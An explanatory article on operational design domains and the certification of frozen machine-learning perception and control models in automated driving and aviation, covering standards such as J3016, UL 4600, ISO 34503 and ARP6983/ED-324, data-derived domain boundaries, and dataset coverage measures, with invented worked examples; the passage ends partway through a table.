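# Operational Design Domains and the Certification of Frozen Perception and Control Models

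## What an operational design domain is and why a frozen model needs one

An operational design domain is the written set of conditions for which developers designed an automated system, including the roads or airspace, weather, light, speeds and other traffic. The term is most common in automated driving, where a company may build a car that steers itself only on motorways in dry weather. Aviation authorities and armed forces also need to define such limits. A machine that depends on a trained model can work very well in the conditions its developers tried and fail without warning in others, so whoever approves it has to know which conditions the approval covers.

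The usual definition of an operational design domain comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016 and published by SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. J3016 defines the domain as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can be limits on weather, place or time of day, or things the road must have or lack, such as lane markings or a median strip.

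One example in J3016 is a feature that drives a vehicle only on fully access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic, in fair weather, and on well-kept road with good lane markings and no construction. The vehicle is inside the domain only when every variable (road type, traffic speed, weather, state of the road) has a value the developer accepts. Rain puts it outside, even if all the other conditions are met. In SAE International's wording, a feature has one domain made of many variables, never several domains.

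*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) lists perception in poor visibility among aviation's reasons for adopting machine learning. Suppose a model finds the runway in camera images during an approach through haze. Its domain might be paved runways with standard markings, daylight, visibility of at least 1,500 metres and an approach angle between 2.5 and 4 degrees. These numbers are invented, but the domain has the same form as one for a road vehicle. It does not include snow-covered runways, so an approval tied to it does not cover them, even if the model would perform well there.

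A small domain can make automated driving much easier. SAE International points out that airport shuttles have driven themselves for decades. They follow a fixed course behind physical barriers, protected from the weather, and do not need modern machine learning. A feature that drives on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather has to be much more capable. A manufacturer may also narrow the domain for revenue or risk management reasons. The domain therefore describes the conditions in which the developer is prepared to vouch for the system, and the system may be able to handle others.

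### The domain and the actual conditions

An operational design domain is a fixed, written commitment about the conditions a system is designed for. It doesn't control the conditions the system meets in use, so the system can still encounter fog even if its domain excludes it.

J3016 describes a Level 3 highway feature, which drives by itself as long as a person is ready to take over on request. The feature requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, it follows a digital map and the vehicle ahead until they reappear. When the lines fade again a little later, for longer, it asks the person to take over. The operational design domain stays the same throughout, but the actual conditions change twice, and only the longer change requires a human driver. SAE International leaves it to the automated system to judge when a passing change has become serious, so someone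 has to build that judgement and show that it works.

The manufacturer likewise assigns the level of automation according to its design intent, and SAE International believes no set of tests could verify that level conclusively. A feature designed to drive anywhere keeps its level even if it encounters a road it cannot handle. A developer's description of its own system, including the level and domain, is therefore a claim for others to check.

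### Frozen models, perception and control

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training examples. In a frozen model, the developer fixes the weights before approval, and they do not change in use.

A frozen model may handle perception or control. A perception model turns sensor data into estimates of what is present and where, such as a pedestrian eleven metres ahead, moving left. A control model turns those estimates into steering, speed or other commands. J3016 makes a similar distinction within the driving task, between detecting and classifying objects and events and executing a response to them. Some developers train one network to do both, but the two jobs still need different evidence. Testers can score a perception model against a stored set of labelled images. Stored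 images can't show how a control model's small errors can build on one another, because its output changes what the sensors see next. A slightly late turn, for example, puts the vehicle in a position that makes the next decision harder. The two jobs also depend on different conditions, mainly light and the appearance of objects for perception, and road grip, load and crosswind for control.

For either job, a test result applies only to conditions like those in the test, because engineers cannot read a model's weights and work out what it will do in others. In conventional software, a line of code traces back to a written requirement, and an engineer who understands the line can say what it will do at a speed nobody has tried. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, describes in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* how this stops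 working when a function is learned. The trained weights take the place of the lowest-level requirements. There may be thousands of them, each doing basic arithmetic, and no one can trace them to what the aircraft is supposed to do. Engineers also have trouble with the standard exercise of listing the ways a component can fail, because they may be unable to identify the model's odd behaviours in advance. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing, first of the component, then of the system and the whole aircraft.

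Tests therefore have to provide assurance that used to come from reasoning about the design, but a test covers only a sample of inputs. Suppose the runway model fails on 0.5% of 10,000 images, all taken in daylight haze. That is decent evidence about other images taken in daylight haze, but it sets no upper limit on the error rate at dusk. If a share s of the images in service comes from conditions outside the test, the overall error rate could be as high as (1 − s) × 0.5% + s. When s is only 2%, that is almost 2.5%, about five times the rate measured in the test.

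This is a worst case. Models often do carry over to conditions somewhat unlike the ones their developers sampled, and they would be of little use otherwise. But finding out how far a given model carries over takes more testing, and a good average score is not enough. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, likewise says that engineers have to establish a model's limits in rare weather and with incomplete sensor data. A written domain sets boundaries for that work, so testers know which conditions to sample from and the authority knows which conditions the evidence is meant to represent.

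### What freezing buys and what it costs

The FAA divides AI into "learned AI", which is static in the operating environment, and "learning AI", which keeps changing there. The designer of a learned system trains it offline and puts the finished version through safety assurance before it flies. The main reason to freeze a model is that the aircraft in service then carries the same weights that the testers examined, so their results apply to it. A model that learns in flight may change within a week, and the test results would then describe an earlier version. The FAA considers it impossible to qualify every version of such a system, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. It treats this as a research topic that may require new regulations, such as recurrent certification. It expects the existing performance-based rules to be adequate for learned AI, although engineers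 will need new methods to show compliance.

Freezing a model does not make it easy to predict. EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, refers on its AI working group's page to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems, whereas the FAA refers to "fixed and deterministic" algorithms. The two descriptions are less opposed than they look. A frozen network run on the same hardware should give the same answer to the same image every time, but nobody can tell from its weights what answer it will give to an untested image.

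The weights are not the only part of the system that has to stay fixed. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their slides on a forthcoming aviation standard, SAE International and EUROCAE group one or more models with the data processing they need and treat the group as a single item for assurance. This seems right, because a new camera with different colour balance can change a model's input even if the weights stay the same, and the old test results would then describe a different system.

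The drawback is that a frozen model must handle new vehicle shapes, repainted signs and a slowly degrading lens with the weights it had when it was approved. The designer may collect data in service and train a better version, but the FAA wants each new version to go through safety assurance again, which limits how often the model can be updated. If conditions drift outside the range the designer first considered, the FAA would handle the problem through the programme that tracks an aircraft's safety in service, as it would for ordinary equipment. A model that kept learning might adapt sooner, but it might also learn something false and become worse, which is the possibility that worries the FAA.

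The standard in those slides has two numbers, ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at EUROCAE. Its first issue likewise covers only non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, that is, from examples with known correct answers. Aviation engineers grade components from A (most severe) to E by how bad a failure could be, and the draft covers nothing above C, which corresponds to a "major" failure. A designer therefore cannot use the standard for a function whose hazard assessment is "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

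Being frozen is not enough for a model to qualify. The first issue excludes models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, even if they are then frozen. The committee has deferred them to a second issue. Reinforcement learning is a common way to train control models, so for now the draft suits perception models, such as one that recognises runways, better than control models trained this way.

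### Certification, safety cases and the standing of the documents

Certification is granted by an authority that can refuse it. Under FAA rules, the aircraft's designer must show that a system performs its intended function and that the design keeps the effects of failures to an acceptable level. An aircraft that already holds a standard airworthiness certificate must be certified again before it can carry AI. The designer remains responsible throughout, and the FAA asks people to treat AI as an algorithm, which cannot be accountable.

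A safety case is the developer's own argument. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment, so the definition already includes the idea of a domain. An authority may ask for a safety case and base its decision on it. A developer may also write one that no authority reads, and the argument's reliability then depends on whoever checked it.

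Using J3016's terms correctly and writing a safety case to UL 4600 does not give a company certification or permission to operate. J3016 is a vocabulary. SAE International states that it "imposes no requirements" and warns readers not to call a feature unsafe merely because it doesn't meet the definition of a given level. Standards dealers still list the edition that SAE International published on 30 April 2021 as current. UL 4600, from the safety-standards organisation UL, does set requirements. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a claim-based safety case, and the standard sets out what that case must address, including the operational design domain. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is the most recent on sale. It covers vehicles that operate without human supervision and added autonomous trucks.

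The two aviation documents are less settled. The FAA (2024) officially released its roadmap in August 2024 and promised periodic updates, but Version I appears to be the only version so far. The roadmap sets out a plan and principles but no certification requirements. ARP6983/ED-324 has been delayed and seems to be still unpublished as of October 2026. In August 2025 the joint committee was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE International's first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved the target to the third quarter of 2026, and the working group's EUROCAE page lists a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

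The draft standard may matter more than the others once it is published. EUROCAE wants authorities to recognise it as a means of compliance, which is an accepted way to show that a design meets the law. EUROCAE also reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has already referred to the draft in its proposed AI rules. Those rules are also not final. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026 and EASA has yet to respond to them. EASA's June 2026 concept paper covers reinforcement learning, so the agency is already considering techniques beyond the first issue of the standard.

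### Four claims behind an approval

An authority that approves a frozen model for use in a domain accepts four claims, whatever the paperwork looks like.

1. The domain is correctly described. The written conditions include everything in the surroundings that affects how well the model works. If low sun washes out the camera and nobody listed the angle of the sun, the freeway car can be inside its domain on paper while its camera sees almost nothing.
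2. The model works inside the domain, and does so in the rare combinations of permitted conditions as well as on an ordinary afternoon.
3. The system or a person notices departure, the moment when actual conditions stop matching the domain. A frozen model on its own will usually return an answer for a snow-covered runway just as it does for a dry one.
4. The response to departure is acceptable. A car that detects fog and promptly stops in a fast lane has noticed the departure and may still cause a crash.

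A strong claim does little to make up for a weak one. Testers draw their cases from the written domain, so a million more test miles may never vary a condition that the domain omits. A monitor that checks only the listed conditions will miss it too, and nothing will trigger the car's response.

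## Writing the domain down

A certifier can check only the parts of a domain that the developer has written down. The developer lists the environmental attributes that could affect the system, sets a permitted range for each, and states which combinations of permitted values are prohibited. The developer also specifies how to measure each attribute and traces each limit to a requirement or a known weakness of the system. Most teams will repeat these steps, because a limit that seems sensible may turn out to involve an attribute that no available instrument can measure.

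### Listing the attributes

Developers of road vehicles can start from a published taxonomy, which is a list of attributes arranged in a hierarchy. The main one is ISO 34503, which ISO (2023) wrote chiefly for vehicles at Levels 3 and 4. It has three top-level headings. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as lanes, junctions, road surface and even movable bridges. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements cover other traffic and the vehicle itself. Each heading branches further. Weather, for example, splits into air temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall. Developers can choose the level of detail, but a broad term includes the narrower ones beneath it, so a developer who writes "junctions" also has to account for roundabouts.

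BSI, Britain's national standards body, published a taxonomy in 2020 as a specification, PAS 1883, whose content fed into ISO 34503. *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying that standard, with more examples and more on the grammar of a domain description.

ISO 34503 also calls the conditions where a system will be expected to work the target operational domain. It states that no practical operational design domain will cover everything that can occur there. If a town has tram tracks that the design domain does not mention, the developer can extend the domain, keep the vehicle off those streets, or give it a safe response when it meets a track. The standard does not cover how to test the attributes or monitor them in use, so a developer can follow it fully and still have most of the safety work to do.

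### A small aircraft with eight attributes

An invented example makes the other steps easier to follow. A small uncrewed aircraft carries a camera and a frozen perception model that detects vehicles on the ground. Its developer describes the surroundings with eight attributes and allows four values for each.

| Attribute | Four permitted values | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Light | above 10,000 lux; 1,000–10,000; 10–1,000; below 10 | light sensor on the aircraft |
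| Precipitation | none; rain up to 2.5 mm/h; heavier rain; snow | weather station at the launch site |
| Ground cover | bare ground; low vegetation; trees; snow | recent aerial images |
| Terrain | flat; rolling; steep; built-up | elevation and building maps |
| Altitude above ground | 50–100 m; 100–200 m; 200–300 m; 300–400 m | laser altimeter |
| Viewing angle below the horizon | 15–30°; 30–50°; 50–70°; 70–90° | camera mount and attitude sensors |
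| Vehicle density | none in view; 1–5; 6–20; more than 20 | operator's estimate before the flight |
| Navigation-signal quality | position error below 3 m; 3–10 m; 10–30 m; above 30 m or no fix | satellite receiver's own error estimate |

These values make 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, which is too many to try one by one on real flights.

The last column causes more trouble than the others. It may be dry at the weather station while it rains over the area the aircraft is searching. The receiver's error estimate can be wrong, particularly if an opponent is interfering with the signal. Vehicle density is the hardest to establish, because nothing on board counts vehicles except the model itself. If the cars in a car park are so dense that the model finds only 12 of the 40, it will put the density in the wrong band. The developer therefore needs a separate source for that value, even a rough one.

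### Combinations and the reasons for a limit

Eight separate ranges allow every combination of values within them, but whether a model works usually depends on the combination. Suppose tests show that this model needs a car to be at least 20 pixels long. If the camera has a focal length of 3,000 pixels, a 4.5-metre car seen side-on from r metres away is 3,000 × 4.5 / r pixels long, where r is the altitude divided by the sine of the viewing angle. The table permits a view from 50 metres straight above, where the car is 270 pixels long. It also permits a view from 400 metres up at 15 degrees below the horizon, where the car is about 9 pixels long and the model will probably miss it.

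The slant range r must be at most 675 metres, since 13,500 / 675 = 20 pixels. At an altitude of 400 metres, the camera must therefore point at least 36 degrees below the horizon. The bands in the table can't represent this limit, because the combination of 300–400 metres with 15–30 degrees contains some usable views (300 metres at 30 degrees gives 22.5 pixels) and many unusable ones. The developer can exclude the whole combination and lose the usable views, or write a conditional rule about distance. ISO 34503 allows either, since it provides for inclusions, exclusions and conditions.

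The 675-metre limit can also be traced to the required pixel size, the car and the lens, so anyone who fits a different lens can see that the number has to change. They could not tell this from a limit of 400 metres copied from an older project. *Setting AI in context* (2022), a case study on automated driving, points out that requirements are valid only in the context their writers assumed. Nobody will notice when an unrecorded assumption stops being true.

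The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* traces such limits to what the system can perceive and what it can do. For example, bright sun at a low angle degrades a camera, and water or ice lengthens a car's stopping distance. The aircraft's distance limit is a perception limit. If the aircraft also had a control model, how well that model held it steady might determine a wind limit, which the table does not include.

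### A form that software can read

People can discuss a domain written in English, but test software needs a machine-readable definition to sort a hundred thousand recorded scenes. ASAM OpenODD provides a standard format for one. ASAM, an association of car makers, suppliers and research institutes that standardises development tools, released version 1.0.0 in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). OpenODD combines a taxonomy with modular rules that include or exclude conditions. Developers can write these in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), in a spreadsheet, or in a language that also describes test scenarios, and can translate one form into another. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a Volkswagen engineer has described how MOIA America implemented OpenODD, so at least one large manufacturer is using it.

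An earlier concept paper by ASAM explains the reasoning. The language has to give every situation a yes or a no, much as a database query either returns a record or does not. Numbers need units unless they are plain ratios. "Heavy rain" becomes, in one of the paper's examples, a rate above 5 millimetres per hour with droplets larger than 1 millimetre. In one of the two draft syntaxes, the aircraft's distance limit might look like this:

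```
MEASURE slant_range TYPE numeric UNITS m
UNSUITABLE vehicle_detection WHEN (slant_range > 675 m)
```

The concept paper also covers attributes the developer does not mention. In permissive mode, everything in the taxonomy is allowed unless a rule excludes it. Restrictive mode is the reverse, so a blank domain allows nothing. In ASAM's example, a permissive domain that does not specify lane width accepts every width in the taxonomy, including 1.5-metre lanes that a normal-sized car could hardly use.

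Restrictive mode seems the better default for an approval, because forgetting an attribute then makes the domain smaller. It only helps with attributes in the taxonomy, though. If the taxonomy has no entry for smoke, neither mode excludes it. ASAM accepts that no taxonomy can be exhaustive and asks only that a domain be complete relative to the taxonomy it uses. That rule is sensible for software, but a certifier still has to ask what the taxonomy leaves out.

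### What UL 4600 demands

UL 4600 starts from the safety case. In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska examine an edition older than the current one and quote its definition of the domain as "the set of environments and situations the item is to operate within". The developer has to specify this domain and a sub-domain for each operating mode, including modes with reduced function. Each safety argument about an autonomous function has to refer to the sub-domain it applies to.

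Their own train design has four sub-domains. In normal operation the train drives itself in any weather, day or night, as long as the signalling system can reach it. In degraded operation it still drives itself, but more slowly, for example because its position is uncertain and it has not yet passed a trackside beacon. In the other two, a person drives it remotely or from the cab. The boundaries between these sub-domains depend on the equipment on board as well as the surroundings, so a list of weather and track conditions would not fully define them.

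The standard gives developers lists of topics as prompts. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes four grades of prompt, from mandatory to recommended. Developers can leave out topics that do not apply, according to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors. But the scope text on GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, requires developers who do not want to cover unstructured environments to disclaim them in the safety case. According to the same text, the lists are not exhaustive, and design teams are expected to add whatever their own domain requires. A reader should then be able to distinguish conditions the developer deliberately left out from those nobody considered.

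According to Underwriters Laboratories, UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, so it does not determine whether the omission was wise. The standard requires an independent assessor, who mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, but Safe Autonomy notes that the assessor can work for the developer. An outside authority still has good reason to read the list of exclusions for itself.

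### From the whole system to the model

The people who write a domain may also care about different conditions from those that affect the model. Phil Koopman, the principal technical author of UL 4600, said in Urgent Communications' *ODD collaboration needed for autonomous-vehicle safety* that regulators and city officials care about snow but "don't know if the car cares". Snow affects a camera model only through the pixel values the model receives.

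EASA defines the domain in two steps. It first describes the conditions for the whole system in terms a pilot would recognise. It then describes the conditions for the AI/ML constituent, its term for the part that contains the trained model. This second description is a model-level domain, stated as properties of the inputs the model receives.

For vision-based landing, the first step might permit "light fog", but an image can't be checked against that phrase. The invented runway model from earlier had a lower limit of 1,500 metres' visibility, which is more precise but still describes the air, not the image. Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength. Contrast fades at roughly the same rate, so a runway d metres away keeps about 0.05^(d/V) of its close-up contrast, where V is the visibility in metres. With V at 1,500, the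 runway keeps 22% of its contrast at 750 metres and 5% at 1,500 metres.

The runway's size in the image also changes with distance. To a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide appears 120 pixels wide at 750 metres and 60 pixels wide at 1,500. If the system has to find the runway from 1,500 metres, the model-level domain must include images with 5% of the original contrast and a runway 60 pixels wide. If 750 metres is close enough, the task is much easier in the same fog. The viewing angle depends on the approach angle, the aircraft's pitch and its distance to one side of the centreline.

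This translation can expose a gap in the first list. Suppose faded paint has halved the usual close-up contrast of a runway's markings. At 750 metres, the markings have about 11% of the normal close-up contrast instead of 22%. The approach is inside the system's domain, because the written conditions set no limit on worn paint, but the image may be outside the model's domain. The developer then has to add the state of the markings to the system's domain or show that the model works at the lower contrast.

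The developer still needs the system's domain alongside the model-level one. Smoke and fog can produce the same average contrast and still look quite different, and a wet lens can blur one corner of an image that passes every whole-image check. Pilots also can't plan a flight around pixel contrast. The developer must therefore also show that the conditions permitted by the system's domain produce inputs permitted by the model-level domain.

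### Three ways to draw the boundary

Most developers ask experts to write the domain early in a project. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) accept that this works when people understand the system and its surroundings well. They think it works less well in complex settings, where the range of one attribute depends on the value of another. An expert can easily name a maximum wind speed but will find it much harder to say in advance how that maximum should change with visibility, runway length and weight.

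Another approach is to start with a broad domain and cut it wherever the risk is too high or the evidence too weak. Haxthausen and colleagues did this for trains. They found that state-of-the-art obstacle detection could be expected to work reliably only up to 120 km/h, so they kept freight trains, metros and trams in their domain and excluded high-speed passenger trains. Each cut has a reason that others can check, and better sensors would justify a wider domain.

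*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists the factors that the validation of an autonomous vehicle should consider, grouped into the domain, the objects and events the vehicle must handle, its manoeuvres, and its faults. Koopman and Fratrik argue that the developer generally has to handle every combination across the four groups or declare it outside the intended operation. When the fleet is large, low probability is a poor reason to ignore a combination. If a combination occurs once in a million trips and the fleet makes 100,000 trips a day, some vehicle will meet it about every ten days.

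Developers can also derive the boundary from recorded data. Records show which combinations of altitude, speed and weather occurred together, including dependencies that no expert wrote down. But they omit any attribute that nobody logged, and they are of little use before the system or a similar one has operated. They therefore work better as a check on an expert list than as a replacement for it. If the list permits a region where no data exist, the developer can collect some or exclude the region.

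### A boundary computed from data

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center automatically derive a domain from a set of records. Each record is a point, labelled as inside or outside the domain, in a space with one dimension per attribute. The method first merges near-identical records, because an hour an aircraft spends in one state is not evidence that neighbouring states are acceptable.

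The method then places a bell-shaped function, or kernel, around every remaining in-domain point xᵢ:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

This affinity is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 further away. The matrix Σᵢ sets how quickly it falls in each dimension. The method combines all N kernels into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If a condition has affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two nearby points and 0 to all the others, its score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold ζ.

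The kernel widths also come from the data. Where points are dense, the width is the median gap between neighbours multiplied by √(ln N), a factor of about 2.6 for 1,000 points. This makes the kernels wide enough to bridge the gaps. Isolated points get much narrower kernels. If a point labelled as outside the domain scores too high, the algorithm finds the kernel that contributes most to that score, shrinks it, and repeats until every such point scores below a fixed limit. Finally, ζ is set using records held back from the construction, so that a new in-domain record scores below ζ with at most a chosen probability, such as 10%.

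A simple alternative to the kernel method is the convex hull, the shape a tight sheet would make around all the points. It fills in any hollow between them. Christensen and colleagues measured how much each method's result overlapped with the true domain, where 1 is perfect. On an artificial domain made of two separate blobs, the kernel method scored 0.855 and the hull 0.488. On one shaped like a banana, they scored 0.775 and 0.338. On a ring the scores were nearly equal, but the hull's errors lay in the hole, where there were no in-domain data.

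The realistic test used preliminary versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. The true domain was known, so mistakes could be counted. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the true domain. However, at the threshold for a 10% exclusion rate, the method accepted only 59% of the in-domain test conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part.

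The method rejects about half the domain despite its 10% limit on false exclusions, because that limit applies only to new records produced in the same way as the old ones. Many of the test conditions came from parts of the domain that the recorded states don't cover. Rejecting them is cautious and probably right for safety, but an operator would lose a great deal of permitted use.

Another test removed a region from the vertical system's domain and checked how often each method wrongly accepted points there. The hull accepted 54.7% of them and the kernel method accepted 4.2%. The kernel method's rate fell to 0.55% once it received examples from that region, labelled as outside the domain.

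The method assumes that the labels are right and that future operation will resemble the recorded operation. Christensen and colleagues did not test what happens when either assumption fails. The kernels also treat attributes as independent of one another close to each point. With sparse data in five dimensions, the overlap at a fixed threshold of 0.5 was 0.029 or less with the default kernel widths, but reached up to 0.591 with narrower kernels. Applying the method directly to the small aircraft would need more work, because the aircraft has eight attributes and some of them, such as ground cover, have no natural distance between values (it is hard to say whether snow is closer to trees or to bare ground).

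The most serious limitation is that the resulting domain shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. A dangerous condition stays in the domain if pilots often flew in it and the records label it as in-domain. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the result as one piece of evidence within a safety case.

### How a written domain goes wrong

The most common weakness in a written domain is probably a missing attribute. Koopman and Fratrik start from the US road-safety regulator's list of road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints", then give examples of what "other" can include. Stop signs may be blue, traffic signals may be horizontal, and a lane may change direction at certain hours. A hurricane evacuation brings temporary traffic rules. Electromagnetic interference, salt spray and smashed insects can affect sensors. Koopman and Fratrik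 describe their own lists, which run for pages, as "almost certainly incomplete".

A taxonomy helps to identify missing attributes. ISO 34503 has a heading for airborne particles, but the small aircraft's table of eight attributes has no row for dust or smoke, so haze can hide every vehicle while the aircraft remains inside its written domain. Comparing the table with the ISO headings would reveal that gap and the missing row for wind in a few minutes, but it would not reveal attributes that the standard also omits.

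Even a complete list of attributes fails if nobody can measure them. The freeway feature in J3016 needs "fair weather" and good lane markings. Those terms are adequate for explaining a definition, but two engineers could disagree about whether drizzle counts as fair. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which adapts the idea to farm machinery, warns against such fuzzy boundaries because precise measurement and reliable assessment of test coverage depend on clear ones. The developer has to replace "fair" with a rain rate and "good" with a contrast, and state where the readings come from.

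A domain can also be measurable but too wide. "Any conditions in which the aircraft can fly" excludes almost nothing, so testers have no clear point at which to stop and a monitor has almost nothing to detect. The train design of Haxthausen and colleagues has some of this problem. Its normal sub-domain allows any weather, yet the same report describes how rain, snow, mist and low sun degrade what the sensors perceive. The design relies on several kinds of sensor to compensate, and the safety case would have to show that they do in the worst weather.

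A very narrow domain is easier to defend but may leave the system idle. Suppose the aircraft's developer tightens the limits on all eight attributes until each is met 80% of the time. If the attributes vary independently, all eight limits are met at once only 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of the time. Even at 95% each, the figure is about 66%. The true figures would differ because real conditions are linked; rain, for example, usually comes with dull light. Still, each extra limit can only reduce the available hours. An operator with a search to finish on a damp evening may fly anyway, and the approval would not cover that flight.

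## Showing that the model works inside the domain

Once the domain is written down, the developer has to support the second of the four claims, that the frozen model works throughout it. The developer usually starts with data that represent the domain and checks which combinations of conditions they include. The developer then runs trials to estimate the failure rate, and a control model also has to run in a loop with the vehicle it steers. For a few models with simple inputs, engineers can also prove some properties mathematically.

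### Data that represent the domain

EASA wants test data to be both complete and representative. Data are complete if they cover every part of the domain, and representative if conditions appear in them about as often as in service. The two aims can conflict. If 2% of flights in service are in snow, a representative set of 500 flights has about ten in snow, which is too few to judge how the model performs in those conditions. A set with equal numbers of snowy and dry flights is better for judging performance in snow, but its average failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in service.

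To check representativeness, the developer needs a target distribution, which is the share of time the system should spend in each condition. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) suggests taking it from operational records if there are any. If there are none, the developer tries reference simulations, then a physical argument, then expert judgement. An attribute with none of these stays marked as undefined.

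They compare the target with the data using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(x) is the target share of condition x and Q(x) is its share of the data, then

D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

D is 0 when the shares match exactly. Here are some invented shares for the small aircraft's four light bands:

| Light | Expected in service | In the test data |
|---|---|---|
| above 10,000 lux | 40% | 60% |
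| 1,000–10,000 lux | 30% | 25% |
| 10–1,000 lux | 20% | 12% |
| below 10 lux | 10% | 3% |

D is about 0.115. Stefani and colleagues rate anything below 0.05 as excellent, below 0.15 as good, and 0.5 or more as a fail. These data would count as good, even though they contain less than a third of the expected share of flights in near-darkness. Stefani and colleagues set these thresholds themselves, as EASA doesn't set any.

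One test of the method used 1.97 million recorded states from simulated encounters between two aircraft. For the difference in altitude, the data reached about 90% of the 100 bins, yet D was 1.04. Most records lay within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, while the target spread across 2,800 feet above and below it. The result shows that data can reach nearly every bin and still be badly out of proportion to the target. It isn't evidence against the collision-avoidance system, because the simulations weren't designed to be representative and the target came from engineering assumptions.

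EASA's guidance also mentions the chi-squared test, but Stefani and colleagues found it unusable here because with so many records it rejects even negligible mismatches. They instead convert its statistic χ² into V = √(χ²/n), where n is the number of records. The altitude data score 0.17, which counts as good. That rating looks doubtful, because V should be close to √(2D) for small mismatches, and the published values don't fit this. The distance between the aircraft has a D of 0.0236, which implies a V of about 0.22, but the published V is 0.0212, about ten times smaller. An extra division by √99, from the 100 bins, would explain the difference. Without that division, the altitude data would score about 1.7 and fail on both measures.

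Both measures also assess each attribute separately, so a dataset can have the right share of rain and the right share of dusk without including any flights in rain at dusk.

*Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* describes a similar problem for automated cars, where it is unclear whether datasets represent real operating conditions. It proposes a partly automated search of a dataset for the domain's attributes. The search uses AI models, which can mislabel a scene, so a developer would still need people to check a sample.

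### Coverage of combinations

The small aircraft has eight attributes with four values each. There are 28 ways to choose two attributes and 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values for each choice, which gives 448 pairs. The other counts work the same way.

| Size of combination | Number in the domain | Number one flight includes | Lower limit on flights to include them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 448 | 28 | 16 |
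| Triple | 3,584 | 56 | 64 |
| All eight attributes | 65,536 | 1 | 65,536 |

A real plan needs more than 16 flights to include every pair, but a few dozen are enough. If the developer excludes high altitude combined with a shallow viewing angle because of the 675-metre limit, that leaves 447 pairs, 3,560 triples and 61,440 full combinations.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) note in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that software engineers test small combinations because interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures in conventional software. A learned model may not follow the same pattern, but engineers can still count the combinations in its data. Combinatorial coverage is the share of valid combinations of a given size that appear in a dataset. If the test flights include 400 of the 448 pairs, their pairwise coverage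 is 89%.

Ordinary flying covers common pairs of conditions quickly but rare ones very slowly. If 2% of flights are in snow, 5% are over built-up terrain, and the two are unrelated, about one flight in a thousand has both. The developer would need nearly 3,000 ordinary flights for a 95% chance of seeing that pair at least once. Planning flights specifically to find it would take far fewer.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, a short paper written with Richard Kuhn and Raghu Kacker, compare two datasets with each other. Let S be the set of combinations in the training data and T the set in the intended conditions. The set-difference measure is

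|T \ S| / |T|

where T \ S contains the combinations that are in T but missing from S. It is 0 if training included every intended combination and 1 if it included none.

If the small aircraft's developer collected all the training data in summer, the data would include no snowfall and no snow on the ground. Even if those flights included everything else, they would cover at most 393 of the 448 pairs, so the set-difference measure would be 55/448, or about 12%. For triples it would be 18%, and for full combinations 44%. Anyone who quotes such a figure also has to give the combination size.

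Cody and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts errors. They trained a network to read handwritten digits using 9,000 upright images, then tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dark it is, and its region in a map of similar images made by a second network. An image counted as uncovered if at least one pair of its values never appeared together in a training image.

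| Rotation | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images | Pairs in rotated images missing from upright ones | Pairs in upright images missing from rotated ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% | 5% | 6% |
| 60° | 27% | 31% | 10% | 7% | 15% |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 9% | 28% |

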